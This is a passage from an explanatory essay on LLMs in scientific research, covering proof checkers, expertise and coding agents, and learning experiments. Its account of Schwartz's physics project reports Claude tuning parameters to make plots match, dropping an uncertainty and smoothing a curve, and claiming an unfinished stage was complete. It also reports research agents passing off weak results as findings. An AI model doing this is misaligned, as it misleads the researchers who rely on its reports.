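ProofCouncil is academic software that calls GPT-6 Astra many times and combines the results. Running it on the ten problems cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. Adamczewski and Bloom set a budget of $300 per problem for FrontierMath Erdős and required the AI to write its answers in Lean. Bloom picked the 68 problems from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty.

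The difference between 3% and 90% comes mostly from the problems. Each First Proof problem is known to have a short proof, whereas an Erdős problem may need a long one or a theory that nobody has developed. A researcher's own problem could be anywhere in between.

Solving 6% of 4,000 major open problems would be extraordinary for any human, since specialists had failed on all of them. The low success rates matter mainly to someone who wants help with one particular problem and can't swap it for an easier one. They also mean somebody has to find the successes among the failures.

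### Why it matters whether someone can check the answer

Most research tasks fall between those with a quick, reliable test of success and those with no such test. A counterexample takes minutes to check and a written proof takes hours or weeks, but it may take years to find out whether a new way to describe a phenomenon is useful.

Checking matters first in training, where reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code because software can mark each attempt right or wrong, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, drawing on MIT Technology Review. Developers can have people rate the answers instead, but this also rewards answers that only look good, which was Demski's complaint.

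Checking matters again when somebody uses the model. Suppose an LLM has a 2% chance of proving a given conjecture in one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%. The first success takes 1 / 0.02 = 50 attempts on average. If a proof checker can verify each attempt, the 49 failures use only computing time. If an expert has to spend three hours reading each attempt, the first success takes an average of 150 hours of reading, nearly four working weeks. Three hours may be too low, as Pixton spent a few days on a single proof with believable gaps.

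Experts also make mistakes. Suppose the expert checks 1,000 attempted proofs, of which 20 are correct, and accepts every correct proof but also 2% of the wrong ones. The expert then accepts the 20 correct proofs and about 20 of the 980 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted proofs are wrong. When so few attempts are correct, an expert who is right 98% of the time isn't reliable enough.

A proof checker avoids both problems, even at the scale of the Riemann proof. Alpöge released that proof as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could read. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein had software compile all the files, list the axioms the result depends on, and check every step again with a second, independently written program. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all of these checks finished without errors.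 A person only has to read the final theorems to confirm that they state the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

The 2% calculation is too optimistic in assuming that attempts on the same problem are independent, because they are not fully so. A 2% success rate across many problems may mean that the model always solves 2% of them and never solves the rest, in which case repeated attempts would not help on any problem. The truth is probably somewhere between that case and full independence, since ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, at about fifty times the cost.

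The same calculation looks much worse for ideas. If 2% of an LLM's suggested research questions were excellent, 200 suggestions would include about four excellent ones. They would help only if somebody could pick them out, and the experts who compared pairs of research ideas in the earlier experiment did no better than chance.

### Research without a proof checker

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment by an overlapping team, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The experiment went as follows:

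1. The team found two papers on AI that their authors had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public.
2. It gave the central question of each paper to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, but none of the findings.
3. The agent had six days, $3,000 for the model, further credits for computing and full access to the web.
4. The original authors reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

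The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions close to those of the human authors, but they tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to the text. So the agents had reasonable initial ideas but later failed to judge whether the evidence was good and when to start over. These abilities are part of a working mental model as defined in the first section, and the agents had no proof checker to rely on instead.

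This evidence is early. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the cause is probably not a fault in one particular system. All of these models are older than the ones that produced the proofs of October and November.

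More recent results support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, extended METR's tests to much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks that software can check, however, METR found that models were still improving exponentially. Judges' taste affects both of the weak results, but it probably doesn't explain why none of the designs was judged useful.

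By April 2026, some AI systems could formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with little human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). A proof checker can confirm that such a conjecture is true, but not that it is worth studying.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own research questions and wrote five papers on them. Two other AI models reviewed the papers and rated them high for correctness (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) but lower for novelty (3.0 and 2.2). In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the main answer was partly predictable from the study's design, a typical sign of a safe question. Because the reviewers were AI models, these scores are better evidence of the papers' relative strengths than of their overall quality.

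### How a proof tests a concept

The strange code in the Unique Games proof only has to make the theorem follow, and Lean can confirm that it does. Nobody had to decide whether the code was natural or would be useful elsewhere, and Moshkovitz thinks there may be another proof that uses a more natural code. The 2026 proofs therefore show that LLMs can invent a concept when there is a stated theorem to test it against. They don't show whether an LLM can recognise a useful concept before there is such a theorem, as Khot did.

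In the queue example from the first section, a researcher might ask an LLM to prove that constant service times halve the average wait. The LLM could surely do this, but the request already contains the important idea, that the variability of service times matters. A researcher who asks what is causing the delays has not yet had that idea, and if the LLM gives a bland answer, no checker will reject it.

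Researchers can sometimes turn the second kind of request into the first. They could simulate 50 queues with the same load and average service time but different mixtures of short and long jobs, show the LLM 30 of them, and ask for a formula that predicts the wait in the other 20. The LLM could try hundreds of formulas, and a program would score each one. The formula with 1 + C² would score best by a wide margin, and the researchers would learn that the wait depends on how much service times vary.

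But whoever set up those simulations had already decided to hold the load constant and vary the service times, and that choice was most of the insight. If the real delays came from jobs arriving in bunches, which the simulations left out, the LLM could find a formula that made correct predictions for all 20 simulated queues and still miss what caused them.

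## How much does the result depend on what the researcher already knows?

A researcher needs some knowledge of the subject to set up a test like the one with 50 simulated queues. Evidence from 2026 suggests that users need a decent but not deep grasp of a subject to get good results from a coding agent. Judging whether a result matters takes more knowledge, usually that of someone who works in the field.

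### What 400,000 coding sessions show

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people worked with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Most were not research sessions, though scientists were among the five largest groups of users. An LLM read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked for three signs:

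- how precisely the user framed the instructions
- what the user asked Claude to verify
- whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user

The rating applies to the task, not the person's profession. A senior engineer asking their first question about Rust, a programming language, is rated a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python is rated an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice the case the script gets wrong.

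Another LLM judged from the transcript whether the user had achieved their goal. A "verified success" also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation.

The study also found that, in these sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

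| Outcome | Novices | Users with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Failure without any code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

These rates come from comparing sessions that match on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad type of occupation. Being a programmer made less difference than knowing the subject. Among sessions that produced code, software workers reached verified success in 34% and everyone else in 29%.

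Experts also got more work out of each instruction. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice's. Much of this gap comes from the kind of work experts bring. Each step up the expertise scale added 9% to the actions and 13% to the output when the type of task, its value, the occupation and the model were held constant. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output.

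### Why intermediate users do almost as well as experts

Most of the improvement in success comes between the novice and intermediate levels. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of a domain gives most of the benefit and deep specialisation adds only a little.

This is plausible because of how the researcher and the agent divide the decisions. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to simulate the queue with 9 arrivals an hour. To catch a faulty simulation, the researcher needs to know roughly what the average time should be and when the question has no answer. An intermediate user knows both. An expert could also derive the formula and write an efficient simulation, but the agent now does those parts.

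The small difference between intermediates and experts could also have more mundane explanations. More than nine in ten intermediate sessions reached at least partial success, so experts had little room to do better on that measure. Experts may also bring harder problems in ways that the study's rough price estimates don't capture. And an LLM that often confuses neighbouring levels of expertise will make the differences between them look smaller than they are.

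The larger gap, between novices and everyone else, may be partly an artefact of rating expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and the passing tests then count as hard evidence of success. Experts reached verified success more than twice as often as novices, but on the looser measure, which requires no such evidence, the rates were closer, at about 92% for experts and 77% for novices.

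The study also can't show that expertise caused the success, because expertise wasn't randomly assigned. It has no data on what happened after the sessions. A session can end with passing tests and a satisfied user and still have produced the wrong average wait, as in the workshop analysis that dropped two jobs. A researcher who doesn't notice such an error will confirm the result, and that confirmation counts as evidence of success. For research, then, the figures probably overstate how often novices get a correct answer.

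### Do experts gain the least?

Experts could reasonably be expected to gain the least from AI instead, because they can already do the work. The best-known evidence for this is METR's early 2025 trial, in which AI slowed down experienced developers on projects they knew well.

Both claims can be true because the Claude Code study measured how well people did with AI but didn't measure how much AI helped them. The table below uses invented figures for work without AI.

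| User | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 15% | 14 points |
| Expert | 25% | 33% | 8 points |

Here the expert gets better results with AI but the novice gains more from it. Nobody has measured the missing column for scientists.

An expert can already do the task well, so AI can mainly change how long it takes. A novice may not be able to finish it alone, in which case the time saved has little meaning and the quality of the result matters. The 1.9-fold speedup that scientists reported to OpenAI assumes equal quality, so it doesn't measure help with work they could not have done alone.

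The gain in speed varies greatly even among experts. Pixton put his at no more than about 15%, while the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz estimated that an LLM made one of his projects ten times as fast. Both know their fields well, so expertise can't explain the difference. Pixton spends most of his time trying to understand something. Schwartz had picked a long calculation whose physics was understood in principle, and most of the work was carrying it out.

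The amount of supervision also depends on the request. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, Liao and colleagues counted how often scientists followed up a request by asking for clarification, checking or revision. Scientists did so after about a third of requests on average, and within the same type of scientific task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise.

This study measures how specialised a request is, not how expert the scientist is, so the result doesn't show that experts check more than beginners do. ChatGPT's first answers may be worse on specialised requests, or scientists may care more about getting those right. Scientists may also have checked some of the other two thirds of answers, since they can run a script or read a paragraph without typing anything further.

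### An LLM as a second-year graduate student

Schwartz's projects show in more detail what an expert contributes. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 on a calculation in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. In *Vibe physics*, he explains the choice of problem by comparing the model with graduate students. First-year students at his institution mostly take courses. Second-years get well-defined projects that use established methods and are guaranteed to succeed. Older students choose their own direction and sometimes realise that the original question was wrong.

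Schwartz thought LLMs had already mastered the coursework, so he picked a second-year problem that he was confident he could solve himself. The problem concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris from electron-positron collisions. The standard approximations break down at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and the project was to correct the prediction there.

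When Schwartz asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, every leading model failed. He then allowed himself to give only written instructions, without editing files or pasting in calculations of his own:

1. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted a plan. Schwartz had the models merge the drafts, and Claude broke the result into 102 tasks in seven stages.
2. Claude worked through the tasks and wrote a summary file for each, so that it could look up earlier results. The first pass took about two and a half hours, though Claude at one point announced that a stage was complete with half its tasks undone.
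3. By the third day Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. Its plots agreed with the simulations.
4. Schwartz read the draft and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match.
5. He spent about another week getting the results right.

One plot was supposed to show three sources of uncertainty, but Claude had left one out because it seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it look smoother. The plot would have looked more convincing to a reader than an honest version.

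The worst error was in the factorization formula, which splits the calculation into simpler pieces. Claude had carried the formula over from a different physical system without adapting it, and all the later work depended on it. Schwartz didn't notice the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was wrong. He then explained the fix to Claude in two sentences, and Claude redid the calculation correctly.

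Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard checks to run, and each one turned up mistakes. He writes that a student who didn't know these checks might need two weeks for each, while Claude needed about five minutes. Checks by GPT and Gemini caught further errors, but all three models missed the same terms in a few places.

Schwartz estimates that the paper would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. Finishing in two weeks is 6.5 to 11 times as fast as working alone, so "tenfold" is near the top of his range. These are guesses about work that never took place, but the saving is probably real and large.

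A novice with the same model could also have produced the 20-page draft, including its wrong formula, in three days, because the time to a draft depended mostly on the model. Turning the draft into a correct paper required someone who recognised that the formula was wrong.

Schwartz concluded that LLMs are creative but lack taste, the sense of which directions might be productive before one has tried them. He wrote that the models had "no clue what an interesting problem is yet".

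### Problems that suit the model

By the summer of 2026, Schwartz was looking for problems that suited Claude instead of trying to make it work like a physicist. He compares the earlier difficulty to an impedance mismatch, in which two systems work well separately but most of the energy put into one never reaches the other, according to DeepTech深科技's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026).

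*Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the problems best suited to current LLMs. Typically, one field is stuck on a calculation that another field learned to do long ago. Few people know both fields, but an LLM has read about both, writes code fluently and can read papers and appendices quickly. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Schwartz still found Claude unable to help with deep conceptual questions.

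Schwartz and Claude built a toolkit for exact calculations, described in *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026). A person sets the targets and standards, the LLM plans the calculation and runs the programs, and the programs compute every number. When a program is missing, the LLM writes one and tests it on cases with known answers. This leaves no opportunity to adjust plots, as happened in December, because the final answer no longer rests on the model's judgement.

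A particle-physics integral in the toolkit counts as solved only if it has a complete formula and a script that calculates its value to any precision on an ordinary laptop. Anyone can then check the result against the original integral digit by digit. Schwartz chose this standard partly to prevent the AI from cheating, since nobody can fake thirty matching digits.

DeepTech深科技 reports that Claude kept to the simplest class of functions until Schwartz directed it to a harder one, the elliptic functions. Within weeks they had solved 30 integrals of this kind. Fifteen reproduced known results by a new method, and nobody had calculated the other fifteen before.

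### Correct, but not interesting

Claude then pointed out that some integrals from particle physics have the same form as integrals in statistics. Suppose a coin lands heads seven times and tails three times, in a particular order, and we know nothing about its bias x. The probability of this sequence, averaged over all possible values of x, is

∫₀¹ x⁷ (1 − x)³ dx = 7! × 3! / 11! = 1/1320

Statisticians call this quantity the evidence and use it to compare models. It is the integral of a product of polynomials raised to powers, as are a large class of the integrals that physicists use to predict particle collisions. A textbook formula is enough for the coin, but realistic models have many unknowns, and biologists usually estimate the evidence for these models by random sampling. The physicists' methods can often give its exact value as a fraction.

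One such connection led to the neutral theory of biodiversity in ecology, which proposes that chance alone explains which tree species in a forest become common or rare. In 2005 Rampal Etienne published an equation for testing this against real tree counts, but it took too much computation to use on a large scale. Claude solved it and applied it to a well-studied forest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where the mix of species changes 4.5 times as fast as the theory allows.

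Schwartz was excited and took the result to James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory. O'Dwyer admired the calculation but expected it to "be met with a shrug by many ecologists", Zinner reports, because they already knew that chance alone couldn't account for a real forest. He suggested subtracting the theory's prediction from the data and studying what remained, where the effects of competition and differences between species appear. The resulting model of tree life histories fits the census data well, and the team is now trying to extend it to other forests.

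In a similar case from population genetics, Claude solved an integral from 1992 about how natural selection affects rare mutations and applied it to DNA from about 730,000 people. Schwartz couldn't tell whether the result was important and wrote to three biologists before his Harvard colleague Michael Desai joined the project. Desai approved of the mathematics but saw limited scientific value in the question, and suggested studying pairs of neighbouring mutations instead.

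The new analysis covered 5.7 billion pairs in the genomes of 113 people from the Gambia. The pairs depart from the standard model of ancestry. Gene conversion, in which a short stretch of one chromosome overwrites the matching stretch of another, explains about 95% of the departure. Nearly all the classic statistical analyses of linked mutations ignored gene conversion, so this result could affect how geneticists reconstruct ancient populations.

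Zinner adds that Claude tended to favour old, highly cited debates, and that in almost every project outside physics the correct result became interesting only after an expert helped steer it. Claude's preference for such debates is understandable, because citation counts are visible in the literature while a field's loss of interest in a question mostly isn't. Schwartz could often see when Claude's praise for a physics result was undeserved, but he had no way to tell in other fields.

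### Who chooses, who judges and what the model does

| | December 2025 physics paper | Forest project | Economics project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the question | Schwartz | Claude at first, then O'Dwyer | The authors of the published articles |
| What the result had to satisfy | Standard checks that Schwartz named | An exact calculation, then agreement with tree counts | The numbers in the articles |
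| Who did the calculation | Claude | Claude, with the toolkit's programs | An LLM, starting from the authors' code |
| Who judged the importance | Schwartz | O'Dwyer | Journals, when they accepted the articles |

The economics project shows what an LLM can do when other people have already settled the question. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran the data and code of 4,452 published articles through one workflow, which is more than any team would have rerun by hand. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. In 496 it sped up a calculation more than tenfold without losing accuracy, and in 923 it added an analysis that fitted the original article's aims and assumptions. A flag may concern a trivial number, so 3,460 is not a count of wrong papers.

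Experts can put some of their knowledge into reusable instructions. Lundstrum (2026), in *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, finds that coding agents do extremely well on calculations that break into steps with a check for each. The instructions from one successful calculation, including warnings about common mistakes, work well for similar ones, which then take hours and little effort from the user. Such instructions can cover how to do a calculation and check it, but they would not have helped Schwartz with the forest, where he was missing knowledge of what ecologists already believed.

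The main lesson for researchers who want to copy Schwartz's method is to involve someone from the relevant field early and ask whether the answer would surprise them. In both biology projects, Schwartz asked after doing the calculation. The calculation was still useful because O'Dwyer's better question relied on it, but the effort could be wasted when a calculation takes a lot of computing or the expert has no better question. Experts' time then becomes the scarce resource. Schwartz and 19 collaborators produced 36 manuscripts from about 400 candidate problems, and all 36 are still being verified.

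Schwartz has worked for Anthropic as a contractor and published both accounts on its website, so he may be too generous about what Claude can do. He has less reason to exaggerate its faults, which changed between the two accounts. The December model made errors that only a specialist could find. By the summer, he was using a newer model and exact programs, and the experts he consulted mostly accepted the mathematics but objected to the question. Part of the improvement came from choosing problems with good checks, so the two accounts don't show how the newer model would have done on the December paper.

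O'Dwyer had an easier task than the experts in the earlier experiment who failed to pick the better of two research ideas. He only had to know what his colleagues had already concluded about forests, not predict whether the calculation would succeed. People usually know what others in their field have concluded.

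## Does using a model weaken the researcher's own understanding?

Researchers need to know their subject to judge an LLM's output, so it would be a serious problem if using one weakened that knowledge. In short experiments, people who let an LLM do the work usually understood the work less well afterwards. People who used it mainly for explanations learned about as much as those without it, and sometimes more. These studies tested programmers and students for a week at most, and nobody has yet followed working scientists for years.

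### The theory in the programmer's head

The worry is much older than LLMs. Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the theory programmers build in their heads as they work, and that the code and documentation are secondary. Someone who has this theory can explain which part of the world each part of the program corresponds to, justify how it is written, and see how best to change it when requirements change.

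This is close to the working mental model described in the first section. Naur compares this to Newton's mechanics. To have that theory, a person must know the laws and also recognise that they apply to pendulums and planets.

Naur's main evidence was the history of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group received the full code, the documentation, many written design discussions and personal advice. Even so, several of its proposals were patches that would have ruined the design and ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers noticed this at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's advice, and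 after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer useful.

Naur's few cases, drawn from his own experience and from people he knew, can't support his conclusion that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its text and documentation alone. But they show that a motivated team with everything in writing can still miss the point of a design. A researcher who has a coding agent write all the code starts out in that team's position.

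The queue from the first section shows what the researcher might miss. A simulation of it can rest on a single rule:

next job's wait = max(0, this job's wait + this job's service time − gap between the two arrivals)

If a job waits 10 minutes and takes 6, and the next job arrives 9 minutes after it, the next job waits 7 minutes. This rule is short and fast, and the program can draw all the service times in advance, so an agent could well choose it.

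Now the researcher wants to know what happens if the server slows down when the line is long. The service times then depend on the length of the line, which this program never counts. A researcher who had worked out the rule would see that the program needs a different structure, while one who had only run it might ask for a patch, such as longer service for any job that has waited half an hour. The patched program would run without an error, but it would simulate a slightly different problem, in which service time depends on how long a job has waited instead of on the length of the line.

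### Illusions of understanding

A researcher who knows that they don't understand something can ask for help or study it. It is worse not to know. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists who trust AI tools as collaborators may come to believe that they understand more than they do. They describe three such illusions:

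- **Explanatory depth.** Scientists think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, for example because a model predicts it accurately. A program that forecasts waiting times well could give a researcher this feeling without showing why jobs wait.
- **Exploratory breadth.** Scientists think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Variable service times are easy to simulate, whereas an unwritten staffing rule is not.
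- **Objectivity.** Scientists think that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its training data and its developers.

The illusions of breadth and objectivity concern whole fields. Messeri and Crockett compare a field that relies on one kind of tool to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease.

Messeri and Crockett's paper is an argument that draws on earlier experiments and reports no new ones. In several of those experiments, people who had searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge. Messeri and Crockett also think the risk may be low when scientists delegate work they could do themselves given enough time, such as writing code.

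### A trial with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when an LLM helps them. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The trial went as follows:

1. Everyone did a short warm-up task without AI.
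2. Everyone then had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. They all had instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution.
3. Everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. It had 14 questions on the library's concepts, on reading code and on finding errors.

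The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz and the group without it about 65%. The paper puts the difference at 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives 67% for the group without AI, but the reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is 15%. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur in only about one in a hundred such trials. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs to supervise an agent.

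The AI group didn't save much time either. It averaged about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
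|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

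The twelve people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, and the other twelve averaged 33%. So the whole loss came from half of the AI users. But people chose these patterns themselves, and the groups are tiny. Those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code may have scored badly because they were already struggling.

Participants also had little reason to learn Trio for its own sake, because Shen and Tamkin paid everyone the same and told them to finish as fast as possible. The quiz came right after the tasks, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research in an Anthropic programme, so they had no commercial reason to find this result.

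### Where other experiments agree

The closest thing to a replication with a coding agent is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-four computer science students built a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves. The students didn't know they would be tested afterward.

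The agent users finished faster and with more accurate code, but scored much lower on questions about their own program. All the students then had to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did little better at this despite starting from better code, and they did worse once the team adjusted for that code's quality. Naur would have expected this, because he saw the ability to modify a program as one sign that a programmer has its theory.

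The experiment had no group without AI, so it compares only two ways of using it. The agent users did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about what would happen if someone changed a piece of the code, which come closest to testing whether a student has a working mental model of it. With 54 students, that exception could be chance, but the clearest loss was in remembering the code and knowing what each piece was for.

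Among the agent users, novices understood their code less well than more skilled students did, but it was just as accurate, so a supervisor who saw only the code couldn't have told the two groups apart.

The larger studies listed in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) have mixed results. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's immediate results but worsened their later results without it, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 participants, ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, participants who could get AI help cheaply improved less than those without it, but the gap could be due to chance.

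### An experiment in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or any similar tool, and about 70% of them did.

Students who had access to AI scored 63.5% on a test without it straight afterwards, while the others scored 56.3%. A week later the scores were 53.9% and 50.0%, so about half of the gap remained. The students who had had access also wrote better essays a week later, when nobody could use AI.

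Most of the AI users had asked ChatGPT to explain things, and their gains lasted. The group that had mainly asked it to write for them, about 9%, handed in better essays on the first day, but their advantage was gone a week later, when they worked without AI. That group had fewer than ten people, so the comparison is only suggestive, although it agrees with the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's recordings.

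The two trials probably disagree partly because their participants had different goals. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn, let both groups study for the same time and paid them according to their performance. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had to finish quickly for a fixed fee, so learning was a by-product of doing the work. Researchers are more like the students when they read about a new field, and more like the programmers when they need to produce a figure quickly.

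The students' topics were also well documented, so their gains are weaker evidence about a researcher's own problem.

The effect may also depend on the researcher's expertise. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to notice what was good about a draft. If the same holds in research, beginners are the most at risk of weakening their own understanding.

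### Do people notice?

Participants in these experiments seem to have judged fairly well how much they learned with AI, whereas the illusions that Messeri and Crockett describe would make people overrate it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the group without AI correctly reported learning more, and some AI users wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Balepur and colleagues' agent users also reported a weaker understanding, but preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. When Contractor and Reyes asked students to estimate how much AI had changed their scores, those with access gave estimates close to the measured effect.

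So on short tasks, people may more often accept a loss of understanding to save effort than fail to notice it. But the gap is hard to miss for someone who has just struggled to recall their own code. Researchers are seldom quizzed on last month's analysis, and they may not find out that they can't explain it until a reviewer asks. Messeri and Crockett's warning could still hold in that situation, which nobody has tested.

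### More proofs than mathematicians can absorb

A whole field can lose its understanding of its results in the same way. *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu's student account of a symposium at Stanford in May 2026, reports that Terence Tao describes research on a proof in three stages. In generation, someone finds an argument, and in verification, someone confirms that it is correct. In digestion, mathematicians work out what they can learn from the argument, connect it with what they already know and simplify it until they can teach it. AI has sped up generation and verification, which have a clear test of success, but digestion depends on people and goes at their pace.

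Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, later divided digestion into three steps: writing the proof up clearly, having the community accept and use it, and putting it into textbooks in its best form. Tao considers the last step the slowest and most valuable, and points out that LLMs learned from its results. He expects "proof indigestion", in which proofs pile up before each step.

Proofs that mathematicians have not yet digested or checked are already accumulating. OpenAI's October 2026 release, described in the earlier section on proofs, consisted of 722 papers. Mathematicians were still trying to digest them in November, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), and OpenAI had not translated all of them into Lean. Tao mentions a website for Erdős's problems that holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many of these have no expert vouching for them, and some submitters said they weren't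 qualified to check them.

Better writing by LLMs may not solve this. Tao thinks a proof can be too polished, with the hard steps reading as smoothly as the routine ones. When people write proofs, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows the reader which steps are hard. As a young man, Tao struggled through the mathematician Jean Bourgain's difficult papers, and he says this taught him how Bourgain thought.

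Tao proposes that nobody should publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, even if software has verified the proof. This rule would delay the publication of verified proofs that nobody understands, even though a mathematician who needs a theorem only as one step in another argument can safely use such a proof.

Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields Medalist like Tao, worries that mathematicians will lose the direct experience of understanding. Faster refereeing and clearer papers would help a field absorb its backlog of proofs, but someone who only reads finished explanations would still miss the experience of working something out. Venkatesh and Tao have both called on mathematicians to say what they want from the future of their field, and *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) is one of the replies.

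### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted something like Tao's rule. Every submission to the 2027 conference must include a video in which an author explains the work. One reason, according to the programme committee's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Submissions are also public and named, and each author may submit at most five. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

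The committee has good reason to worry about having enough reviewers. The two previous editions received about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. At three reviews per paper, a common number, the committee would need about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400. AI may not be the only cause of the rise, but the number of people able to judge such papers can't have doubled in a year.

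A video is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an LLM wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, especially questions about what would happen if an assumption changed. Still, an author has to go through the argument once to record a video, and having their name attached gives them a reason to do it properly.

Checking takes up more time in other sciences too. The scientists in Google's survey reported time spent on checking, a pull towards safer questions, and a backlog of untested hypotheses. We should expect this backlog, because an LLM can suggest a hundred hypotheses in an afternoon, while a laboratory can test only a few in a month.

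### More papers on fewer topics

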